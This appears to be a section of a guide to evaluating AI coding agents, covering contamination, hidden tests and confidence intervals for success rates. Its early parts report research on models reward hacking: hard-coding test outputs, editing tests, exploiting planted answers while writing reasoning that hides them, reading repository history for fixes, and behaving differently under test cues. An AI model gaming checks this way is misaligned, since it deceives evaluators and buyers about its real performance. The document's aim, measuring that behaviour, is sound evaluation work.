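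A random split is sometimes appropriate. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 problems at random from about 53,000 because they wanted to predict the course of training on problems of that kind. Similarly, a buyer whose own repositories supplied the training bugs will face future bugs in familiar code. For that buyer, training on older bugs and testing on newer ones comes closer to how the agent will be used.

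Reinforcement learning is also only the last of several training stages. Earlier stages usually train the model on a large part of the public web, which may include the fix for a bug that the company considers new. Evaluators call this *contamination*. Private bugs avoid it, as do bugs fixed after the model's training data ends. One sign of contamination is a sharp drop in success from bugs before that date to similarly difficult bugs after it. Another is a repair that reproduces details of the original fix that the agent could not have worked out from the bug report.

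Once the sample is drawn, the company should freeze it, along with the grader and the rules for excluding faulty tasks. Otherwise it may be tempted to look through the failures and exclude some as unfair. Dropping ten of 28 failures this way would raise the agent's score from 72 out of 100 to 72 out of 90, or 80%, even though the agent hadn't changed. A fair rule removes faulty tasks whether the agent passed or failed them. An outsider who holds a copy of the original list can spot missing tasks. Even a frozen sample becomes less reliable if developers keep testing new versions on it.

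The agent must not have access to the answers or the grading tests. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) planted the correct answers to mathematics problems in the prompts, disguised as problem numbers. Training accuracy rose steeply while test accuracy stalled, and the model could write plausible reasoning that never mentioned the number. To identify which responses relied on the planted answer, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one. If the model had been right before and was now wrong, it had relied on the planted answer.

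For bug repairs, the repository's history often contains the solution, and Wang and colleagues mention coding agents that read it in later changes. The evaluator can delete everything recorded after the bug report and search the agent's command log for attempts to find the solution. Internet access is harder to deal with, because blocking it keeps the agent from looking up the solution but makes the test unrealistic if the agent will have access in use. The evaluator can avoid this conflict by choosing bugs whose fixes are not yet public.

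The last step is to run the final policy afresh on every task, with the same prompt, tools, temperature, time limit and number of attempts that customers will get. This excludes attempts saved from earlier versions and lucky runs picked from several. If someone else then reruns a few dozen of the tasks, they will find any large discrepancy in the results.

Prompt wording alone can greatly change a model's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues told a model to pass a set of read-only tests "by any means necessary" and added that printing the expected outputs would count as success. The model took shortcuts in 22% of attempts, but in only 0.9% when those sentences were removed. When the model could edit the tests, however, the rate was 16% with the phrase and nearly 20% without it.

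### Visible and hidden tests

Coding agents need to run tests as they work, so an evaluator can give the agent some of a task's tests and hide the rest until it has finished. A program that only stores the answers to the visible tests will probably fail the hidden ones.

If a faulty program fails a share q of the tests that the evaluator might have hidden, then k hidden tests chosen at random catch it with a probability of about

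1 − (1 − q)^k

If a program fails 30% of the tests in a collection, ten hidden tests drawn at random from it have a 97% chance of catching the fault. If the program fails only 10%, the chance drops to 65%. If no test in the collection exposes the fault, hiding more of them will not catch it.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, tried the method on hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents, which could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers used automatic checks and human review to sort the solutions into legitimate attempts, hard-coded answers and *heuristics*, which handle many cases without solving the problem in general. One kind of heuristic solves small inputs correctly and returns 0 for all large ones.

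The table shows how Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did on the 145 problems with unambiguous tests. The counts are converted from the published percentages.

| Type of solution | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Hard-coded answers | 0 | 1 | 2 |

On the visible tests alone, Claude Code's success rate would be 70 out of 145, or 48%. The hidden tests lower it to 44%, and removing the three heuristics that passed every test gives 42%. Those three passed because the benchmark's tests for the problem covered the possible inputs poorly, and the hidden tests came from the same collection. Someone who writes new tests from the problem statement has a better chance of catching such a program. Jiang and colleagues also found 150 recorded attempts in which shortcuts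 passed hidden tests.

The gap between visible and hidden results was small for Claude Code, which Gabor and colleagues had not trained on these visible tests. The gap can be much larger when a model is rewarded for passing the visible tests. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on short Python problems, showing it one test per problem and rewarding it for passing that test. They trained it ten times from different random starts and tested each resulting model on 60 other problems. In seven of the runs, the model passed the visible test on 90% to 100% of these problems, with a median of 98%, but passed all the tests on only one of the 60 (1.7%).

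The 60 problems were new to the model, but a developer who graded them with the visible test would still have reported a success rate of about 98%. The model could solve some of the problems. When the researchers added a penalty for suspected cheating, eight of ten runs passed all the tests on between 23% and 45% of them.

The size of the gap does not measure success either. One of the ten original runs passed the visible test on 8% of problems but did not pass all the tests on any problem. The researchers' rule still classed that run as "alive and honest" because the difference was small.

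A failed hidden test also doesn't prove that an agent cheated. Khalifa and colleagues warn that ordinary programming errors produce the same pattern. Both legitimate Claude Code solutions in the middle column of the table failed just one hidden test, which can happen when a program is too slow or misses an unusual case. In another experiment by Jiang and colleagues, more than a third of the solutions that passed the visible tests and were classified as honest by a language-model judge failed hidden tests.

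The reason a program fails doesn't affect the success rate, because a program that fails a valid test is wrong whether or not the agent cheated. A developer deciding what to fix does need to know the reason, which requires reading the code. Khalifa and colleagues had a small language model do this, and its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

Hidden tests do not replace fresh tasks. An agent that has memorised the correct fix for a training bug will pass every test of that fix, visible or hidden, but may still fail to fix a new bug. If a developer starts using the hidden tests as reward, they become part of the training grader.

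### The wrong population

Even when training has not touched a sample, its results apply only to the population it came from. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested a robot policy for folding shirts from carefully matched starting positions. From four of these positions, it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganised, the researchers ran the same policy from the same four positions and it failed all eight times. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would have been roughly one in 4,000. More trials before the reorganisation would have given a more precise success rate only for the laboratory as it was then.

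A buyer of the coding agent runs the same risk if the company's 100 bug reports come from small Python projects and the buyer maintains a large banking system. If the buyer's bugs differ from the sample only in how common each kind is, the buyer can reweight the results using the formula for the success rate over a population. Reweighting can't estimate how well the agent handles kinds of bugs missing from the sample, so the buyer would need to supply some of those bugs and test the agent on them.

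### Policies that recognise a test

Test tasks may also be tidier than real ones or come with a prompt that no customer would write. A policy that picks up on these cues may behave differently in real use.

Khalifa and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of split with *inoculation prompting*. During training, they instructed a model to exploit the flaw in its puzzle environment. When they removed the instruction for the evaluation, the cheating almost disappeared. The same model could behave either way, so an evaluator who used only the prompt without the instruction would have seen almost none of the cheating. The cue was an explicit instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that models detect tests unaided. Subtler information can also change behavior. The late version of o3 became far more likely to break its promise after reading that its grader rewarded finishing the task.

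An evaluator can make it harder for the agent to recognize a test by drawing tasks from real customer requests and running them through the same software that customers use, with nothing in the files or prompt to mark them as a test. Some cue may still remain, so the company should also check a sample of repairs that the agent made in ordinary use. If those are much worse than the test repairs on similar bugs, the agent may be treating the test differently, or the test may differ from real use in some unnoticed way.

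## The standard error and interval for a small evaluation

In the invented example, the independent grader passed 72 of the agent's 100 repairs on fresh bugs. The *standard error* is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because it is based on only a sample. A *confidence interval* uses the standard error to give a range of plausible true rates.

### The standard error of a success rate

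Score each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the true success rate is p, the average score is p, and the variance (the average squared distance from p) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent scores add up, so the total over n attempts has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

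SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The evaluator doesn't know p, so they substitute the observed rate. For 72 successes in 100 tasks, the estimated standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/100) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. This covers all of the sampling error if the evaluator drew the tasks independently and the agent attempted each one once.

Over repeated samples, the observed rate roughly follows a bell curve, and the approximation improves as n grows. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the usual 95% interval, called the normal or Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the coding agent, this is 72% ± 8.8 percentage points, or about 63% to 81%.

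The 95% is a property of the method. If many evaluators each drew their own 100 bugs and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually contain it is called the method's *coverage*, which can be well below 95% for the normal interval.

### Where the normal formula breaks

Suppose the company had tested only 20 bugs and the agent had repaired 18. The standard error would be 6.7 points and the normal interval would run from 77% to 103%. If the agent had repaired all 20, the standard error would be zero and the interval would be the single point 100%, even though 20 successes don't prove that the agent never fails.

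Both results come from using the observed rate to compute the standard error. An agent with a true rate of 90% has a 12% chance of repairing all 20 bugs. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, although the correct value is 6.7 percentage points.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed normal intervals for real models on a 20-question test of tool use. Some intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

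Adding tasks doesn't help much if failures stay rare. With 14 or more tasks, even thousands, the normal interval extends above 100% whenever the policy fails one, two or three of them. A policy with a true success rate of 99% gets a perfect score on 100 tasks 37% of the time. The normal interval misses the true rate whenever this happens, so its coverage for this policy is only about 63%.

### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta intervals

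The *Wilson interval* fixes the problem by computing a separate standard error for each candidate value of the true rate. It includes each candidate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 18 successes in 20 trials, the observed rate is 90%. If the true rate were 98%, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the observed rate would be 2.6 standard errors away, so 98% is excluded. If the true rate were 70%, the standard error would be 10.2 points and the observed rate would be just under 1.96 standard errors away, so 70% is included.

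Solving for the two borderline candidates gives a formula, with z = 1.96:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of the Wilson interval is slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate is, about where the rate would be with two more successes and two more failures. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes a shortcut by Agresti and Coull that uses this fact. It adds two successes and two failures to the real counts, then applies the normal formula. For 72 successes out of 100, the shortcut gives 62% to 80%, the same as Wilson to the nearest percentage point. For 18 out of 20, it gives 68% to 98%, which is a little wider than Wilson.

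The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It excludes a candidate rate if that rate gives less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. When all 20 repairs succeed, the lower limit is the rate p at which p²⁰ = 0.025, which is 83%. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

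The *Beta-posterior interval* is Bayesian. The evaluator starts by treating all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. After s successes and f failures, the updated beliefs follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. An evaluator who accepts that starting point can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval, an interpretation that is not valid for the other methods.

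| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 of 100 | 63.2–80.8% | 62.5–79.9% | 62.1–80.5% | 62.5–79.9% |
| 18 of 20 | 76.9–103.1% | 69.9–97.2% | 68.3–98.8% | 69.6–97.0% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 83.9–100% | 83.2–100% | 83.9–99.9% |

For 72 out of 100, the company's choice of method hardly matters. But for 20 tasks, a buyer using the normal interval would rule out true rates in the low 70s that the other three methods allow.

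When an evaluation has no failures, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 attempts without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

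For 20 successes out of 20, the rule gives a lower limit of 85% for the success rate, compared with 83% from Clopper–Pearson. The rule's limit is higher mostly because it is one-sided. It allows the whole 5% chance of error at the lower limit, while a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.

For an ordinary pass rate, the Wilson interval is a good default. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that statisticians often recommend it for general use and says the normal interval "cannot be recommended". Clopper–Pearson suits a contract or a safety claim, where an interval that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) gives much the same advice, reserving Clopper–Pearson for cases where it is essential to be conservative.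 It also points out that Bayesian intervals never contain certain true values. In the last row of the table, for example, the Beta interval stops at 99.9%. A policy that never fails would score 20 out of 20 every time, so its interval would always exclude the true rate of 100%.

The Beta posterior is still useful when someone wants the probability that the true rate exceeds a threshold, such as 65%, or when the evaluation needs a more elaborate model. The rule of three is enough for estimating how often a bad outcome might happen when nobody has seen one yet.

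### How often the intervals are right

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true rate, so Bowyer and colleagues used simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), for 80,000 evaluations in total. They then computed intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate.

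At 100 tasks, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer tasks. *Bootstrap* intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also performed poorly. Coverage for the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95% at every evaluation size, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The simulation favours the Beta interval because it drew true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates concentrated near 50%, or near the high or low end. The Beta intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this error shrank quickly as the number of tasks grew.

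In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran separate simulations with 12 true rates between 2% and 98%. Seven of these rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the normal formula does worst. Arawjo also drew small subsets from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the full-benchmark score as the truth. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

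| Tasks | Normal, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Normal, real results | Wilson, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

On the real results, the normal interval came close to its stated coverage once there were 80 to 100 tasks. Success rates near 0% or 100% lower the average coverage in the simulations, so the shortfall depends on the policy's success rate as well as the number of tasks. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results and strongly advises against the bootstrap with fewer than 100 tasks.

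These are averages over many true rates, and the Wilson interval's coverage can fall below its nominal level at a particular one. For a policy with a true success rate of 99% tested on 100 tasks, its calculated coverage is 92%, compared with 63% for the normal interval and 98% for Clopper–Pearson. This is one reason to prefer Clopper–Pearson for a high-stakes claim about a policy that rarely fails.

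Miller recommends the normal formula, but for evaluations with "a large number of questions", and most of the benchmarks in the paper's examples have thousands. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works at that size. If the coding agent had repaired 720 of 1,000 bugs, the normal interval would be 69.2% to 74.8% and the Wilson interval 69.1% to 74.7%. One of Miller's examples has only 164 questions, with an invented score of 83.6%. Its normal interval is 78% to 89% and its Wilson interval 77% to 88%, so the choice of formula still matters little.

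There is still a small disagreement about whether to use the better methods at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues would, because these methods are just as easy to compute and do no worse on large samples. They decline to name a sample size at which the normal formula becomes safe, because this depends on the case. An evaluator who always computes the Wilson interval doesn't need such a threshold.

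### Tasks that come in clusters

These formulas all treat the 100 bugs as independent draws. Suppose the bugs come from 20 repositories, five from each. If a repository is well organised and documented, an agent that repairs one of its bugs will probably repair the next. Five results from one repository therefore carry less information than five results from different repositories. A group of tasks with a common source is called a *cluster*.

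Let r be the correlation between the results for two bugs from the same repository. If each repository supplies m bugs, every bug has m − 1 partners, and each partner adds r times the variance of a single result. The variance of the success rate is therefore multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)r

Survey statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. If r is 0.3, it is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.2, from 4.5 to 6.7 points, and the 100 bugs give about as much information as 45 independent ones (100/2.2). Using this *effective sample size* in the Wilson formula in place of 100 widens the interval from 62–80% to 58–83%.

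An evaluator can also estimate the standard error directly from the results, using a formula that Miller takes from the social sciences. When the clusters are the same size, the evaluator starts with the number of repairs that passed in each repository and subtracts the number expected at the overall rate, which here is 5 × 0.72 = 3.6. The evaluator then squares these differences, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the total number of bugs.

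Suppose the 72 repairs were distributed as follows.

| Repairs that passed, out of 5 | Repositories | Squared difference from 3.6 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1.96 | 15.68 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.56 | 7.68 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.76 | 20.28 |

The contributions add up to 44.8. Dividing the square root of that sum, 6.7, by 100 gives a standard error of 0.067. If the bugs were unrelated, we would expect all five repairs to pass in only about four of the 20 repositories, and the sum would be about 20.

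Miller applied the clustered formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks and compared the results with the ordinary standard errors. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the 9,622 questions Miller lists give about the same precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test but with only three or four questions per passage. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it was 1.88. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, close to the made-up value in the coding agent example.

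The only direct measurement here for code repositories is much lower. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, examined 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found a median within-repository correlation of 0.034, with most submissions between 0.007 and 0.073. Much of this small correlation arises because some repositories have harder tasks than others. Qiu also tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each problem from a template by changing details such as the numbers. The correlation between variants of the same problem was about 0.74. The table applies these correlations to 100 tasks in groups of five, with a success rate of 72%.

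| Source of the correlation | r | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tasks | 0 | 4.5 points | 100 |
| SWE-bench Verified repositories | 0.034 | 4.8 points | 88 |
| The invented company's repositories | 0.3 | 6.7 points | 45 |
| GSM-Symbolic templates | 0.74 | 8.9 points | 25 |
| Tasks in a group always pass or fail together | 1 | 10.0 points | 20 |

The invented company's evaluation may therefore be worse off than a typical one on bug reports. But SWE-bench Verified covers only 12 Python repositories, and the code of a company's customers could vary much more. The correlation also depends on the model, so the company should estimate its own.

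Qiu measured the effect of ignoring clusters. Each simulated evaluation used 100 GSM-Symbolic problems with the same mix of difficulty, drawn from 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates. Qiu repeated each draw 1,000 times and recorded how much the scores varied and how often an ordinary 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool.

| Templates × variants | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Coverage of ordinary interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
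|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, so the evaluator could not have told from it that anything was wrong. Coverage is above 95% in the first row because 100 templates are a large share of the 250 available, which makes the scores vary less than the formula predicts.

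The last column shows a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, a method closely related to Miller's clustered formula. It improves coverage a great deal, but coverage is still too low with only ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, with 40 tasks per evaluation, the equivalent method had 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, because results from a single repository contain no information about how much repositories differ.

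Bowyer and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulated clusters. In small samples, intervals from both the ordinary and the clustered normal formulas fell short of their stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster reached the stated coverage across the sizes they tested. This again agrees with Miller after taking sample size into account, since Miller's three benchmarks have between 250 and 1,045 clusters.

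Qiu corrects the ordinary interval by estimating the correlation from earlier results, such as those of previous models on the same benchmark, and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard error rises from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured spread of 9.2. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench Verified. The method was unreliable for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

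Drawing from more sources is better because it avoids the problem. If the invented company adds 100 more bugs from the same 20 repositories, its standard error falls only from 6.7 to 6.1 points, compared with 4.7 if the new bugs come from 20 other repositories.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Instead of collecting more bugs, the company could run the agent several times on each of the 100 it has. To see what that buys, split the variance of a single result into two parts. One comes from differences between tasks, since some bugs are easier than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this data noise. The other is prediction noise, which comes from the agent sometimes passing and sometimes failing the same task. With k attempts at each of n independent tasks,

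SE² = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / k) / n

More attempts per task reduce only the variance within tasks, which is divided by the number of attempts, k. In Miller's example, the success rates on individual tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the average variance within a task is 1/6. Two attempts per task reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

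The gain is smaller for an agent that behaves more consistently. Suppose the coding agent always repairs 60% of bugs, repairs another 24% half the time and never repairs the remaining 16%. Its success rate is 72%, the variance between tasks is 0.1416 and the average variance within a task is 0.06. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 100 bugs, which don't account for clusters.

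| Attempts per bug | For new bugs | For these 100 bugs only | Wrongly treating every attempt as a new bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

Ten attempts at each of 100 bugs take as much computing as one attempt at each of 1,000 bugs, but the standard error is 3.8 points instead of 1.4. Entering 720 successes out of 1,000 attempts in the usual formula still gives 1.4 points, which is far too small. The correct procedure is to average the attempts for each bug first, then calculate the standard error from the spread of the 100 averages. If the bugs are clustered, the evaluator groups those averages by repository as before.

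Agents vary a good deal from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each combination of three models, two software set-ups and two temperatures ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences led to different approaches to fixing the bug.

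These measurements also show roughly how much repeated runs could reduce the standard error. Devstral-2, one of the models, averaged 63.5% in one set-up, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The ordinary formula for 500 independent tasks gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so variation between runs accounts for about a quarter of the variance. Even with unlimited attempts at each task, the standard error would still be about 1.9 points. For a less consistent model, DeepSWE-preview, which averaged 34.4% in the other set-up, variation between runs accounted for about half of the variance.

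Some evaluators set the temperature to zero to make the results repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied between runs at temperature zero, with standard deviations above 1.5 points in some configurations, because the software that runs the models is not fully deterministic. Using temperature zero can also change what the evaluator measures. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

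Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, for a related reason. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong. The noise within each question disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce that variance.

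Repeated attempts at the same task are still worthwhile when new tasks are expensive and the agent's results vary between attempts, or when the buyer wants to know how consistent the agent is. They also show which tasks the agent solves only sometimes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full guidance behind NIST's summary, uses explicit statistical models to separate the sources of variance and estimate each task's difficulty. When two policies attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task cancels part of the variation due to difficulty.

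### What the interval leaves out

The company's interval of 62% to 80%, or 58% to 83% if its bugs are as clustered as in the example, accounts only for sampling error. It is an interval for the rate at which the independent grader passes the agent's repairs, including any it passes by mistake. Correcting for the grader's errors adds further uncertainty, because the error rates also have to be estimated from a sample.

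The interval also doesn't account for a change in the population. For the shirt-folding robot, the Wilson interval was 43% to 82% before the laboratory's reorganisation and 0% to 32% after it, so the two ranges don't overlap.

Finally, the interval applies to only one trained policy. Training the same model again with a different random seed can produce a better or worse policy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes how this kind of variation made many reported improvements in deep reinforcement learning hard to interpret, and how researchers came to recommend interval estimates over several runs. In the access-rule experiment, the true scores from the two runs with the exact grader differed by about three times the standard error of either score.

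A buyer who will use only this version of the coding agent can ignore variation between training runs. But if the company retrains the agent every month and advertises 72% for all versions, or claims that its training method produces agents this good, each training run counts as one observation. With only one run, the company cannot estimate how much the next agent's success rate might differ.

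## Comparing two policies and deciding how many trials to run

The invented company trains a new version of its coding agent and wants to know whether it beats the old one, which repaired 72 of 100 fresh bugs. The company could start by drawing an interval around each version's success rate and checking whether the two overlap. If they don't, the difference is probably real, but the company learns very little from an overlap, because intervals can overlap even when the evidence for a difference is fairly strong.

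### Why overlapping error bars mislead

Suppose the new agent repairs 84 of a separate set of 100 bugs from the same population. The normal intervals are 63% to 81% for the old agent and 77% to 91% for the new one. Both agents could have a true rate of 79%, but only if the old agent was unlucky and the new one was lucky, which is less likely than either alone.

It is better to put an interval around the difference itself. For separate samples the variances add, so

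SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The two standard errors are 4.5 and 3.7 points, so the standard error of the difference is 5.8 points. The 95% interval for the difference is 12 ± 11.4 points, or roughly 1 to 23. It excludes zero, so the difference is *statistically significant* at the 5% level. This means two equally good agents would produce a gap this large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

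When two policies' rates have the same standard error, their difference becomes significant once the rates are 2.8 standard errors apart, but their confidence intervals overlap until the rates are 3.9 apart. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for ranking robot policies, gives this as a reason to test differences directly, because comparing intervals leaves many policies tied.

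### Running both policies on the same tasks

Suppose the company instead runs the new agent on the same 100 bugs as the old one, and the new agent repairs 82. The table compares the two sets of results.

| | New agent passes | New agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent passes | 69 | 3 |
| Old agent fails | 13 | 15 |

Each bug scores +1 if only the new agent repairs it, −1 if only the old agent does, and 0 otherwise. The average score, (13 − 3)/100 = 0.10, is the difference in success rates. The variance of the scores is 16/100 − 0.10² = 0.15, so the standard error is √(0.15/100), or 3.9 points, and the interval for the difference is about 2 to 18 points. If the company had treated the results as separate samples, the standard error would have been 5.9 points and the interval −2 to 22, and it could not have ruled out equal success rates.

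The gain comes from the bugs that are easy or hard for both agents, whose difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Miller gives a general formula:

SE of the paired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two agents' results on the same task (0.58 in the example). Miller calls the reduction "free" because it requires only keeping the result for each task.

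*McNemar's test* uses only the 16 bugs on which the agents disagree. If the agents were equally good, each of these bugs would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 13 or more heads in 16 tosses is 1.1%. The test also counts equally lopsided results in the old agent's favour, which doubles the chance to 2.1%. This is the *p-value*. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this calculation, the exact form of the test, to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses a bell-curve approximation instead, but only when there are at least 25 disagreements. With 16, the company should use the exact form.

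Both calculations treat the bugs as independent. If they are clustered, the company should group the differences by repository, as it would for a single success rate. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that clustering had a large effect for one pair of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 questions would have been enough to detect that gap if the questions were independent. But the gap came largely from particular subjects, and treating each subject as a cluster raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

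Evaluators can't repeat a physical trial exactly, but they can match the starting conditions for both policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues did this in their shirt-folding tests, where two policies had success rates of 72% and 80% from the same five starting positions. Both policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had started from the easy positions more often than the other, it would have looked much better for that reason alone.

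### How many trials a comparison needs

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. To plan a comparison, the evaluator chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, the acceptable false-positive rate (usually 5%) and the power (usually 80%).

Take separate samples of n tasks each, and true success rates of 60% and 70%. If the two policies were equally good, at 65%, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35/n), or 0.675/√n. The observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 times that. With the true rates at 60% and 70%, observed differences centre on 0.10, with a standard error of √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)/n), or 0.671/√n. For 80% of them to clear the threshold, the threshold has to lie 0.84 standard errors below 0.10:

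1.96 × 0.675/√n + 0.84 × 0.671/√n = 0.10

Solving this gives √n ≈ 18.9 and n ≈ 356 trials per policy, or 712 in all. Even then, the evaluator will miss the difference one time in five.

When both policies attempt the same tasks, the number of tasks needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the per-task difference) / gap²

The table compares the two designs, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the policies' results.

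| True success rates | Separate tasks, per policy | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 82 | 41 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 177 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 | 735 |
| 60% and 62% | 9,335 | 4,667 |

Halving the gap between the policies roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. Pairing at this correlation halves the number of attempts, and because both policies attempt the same tasks, it cuts the number of tasks to collect by three quarters. To distinguish 60% from 70%, the company would need 177 bugs instead of 712.

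The saving on real benchmarks is similar. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons among five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions for 80% power to detect a gap as large as the one observed. These 11 included all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less and none with gaps above 5 points. (Kotawala attributes the formula for separate samples to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is a paired one.)

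This standard is stricter than statistical significance. One of the seven was a gap of 0.46 points between Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on 10,042 questions. The approximate form of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact form gave 0.054, so a claim that one model is better would depend on which form the evaluator chose. When a comparison falls short of the standard, the benchmark is too small to separate the two models reliably, but they may still differ.

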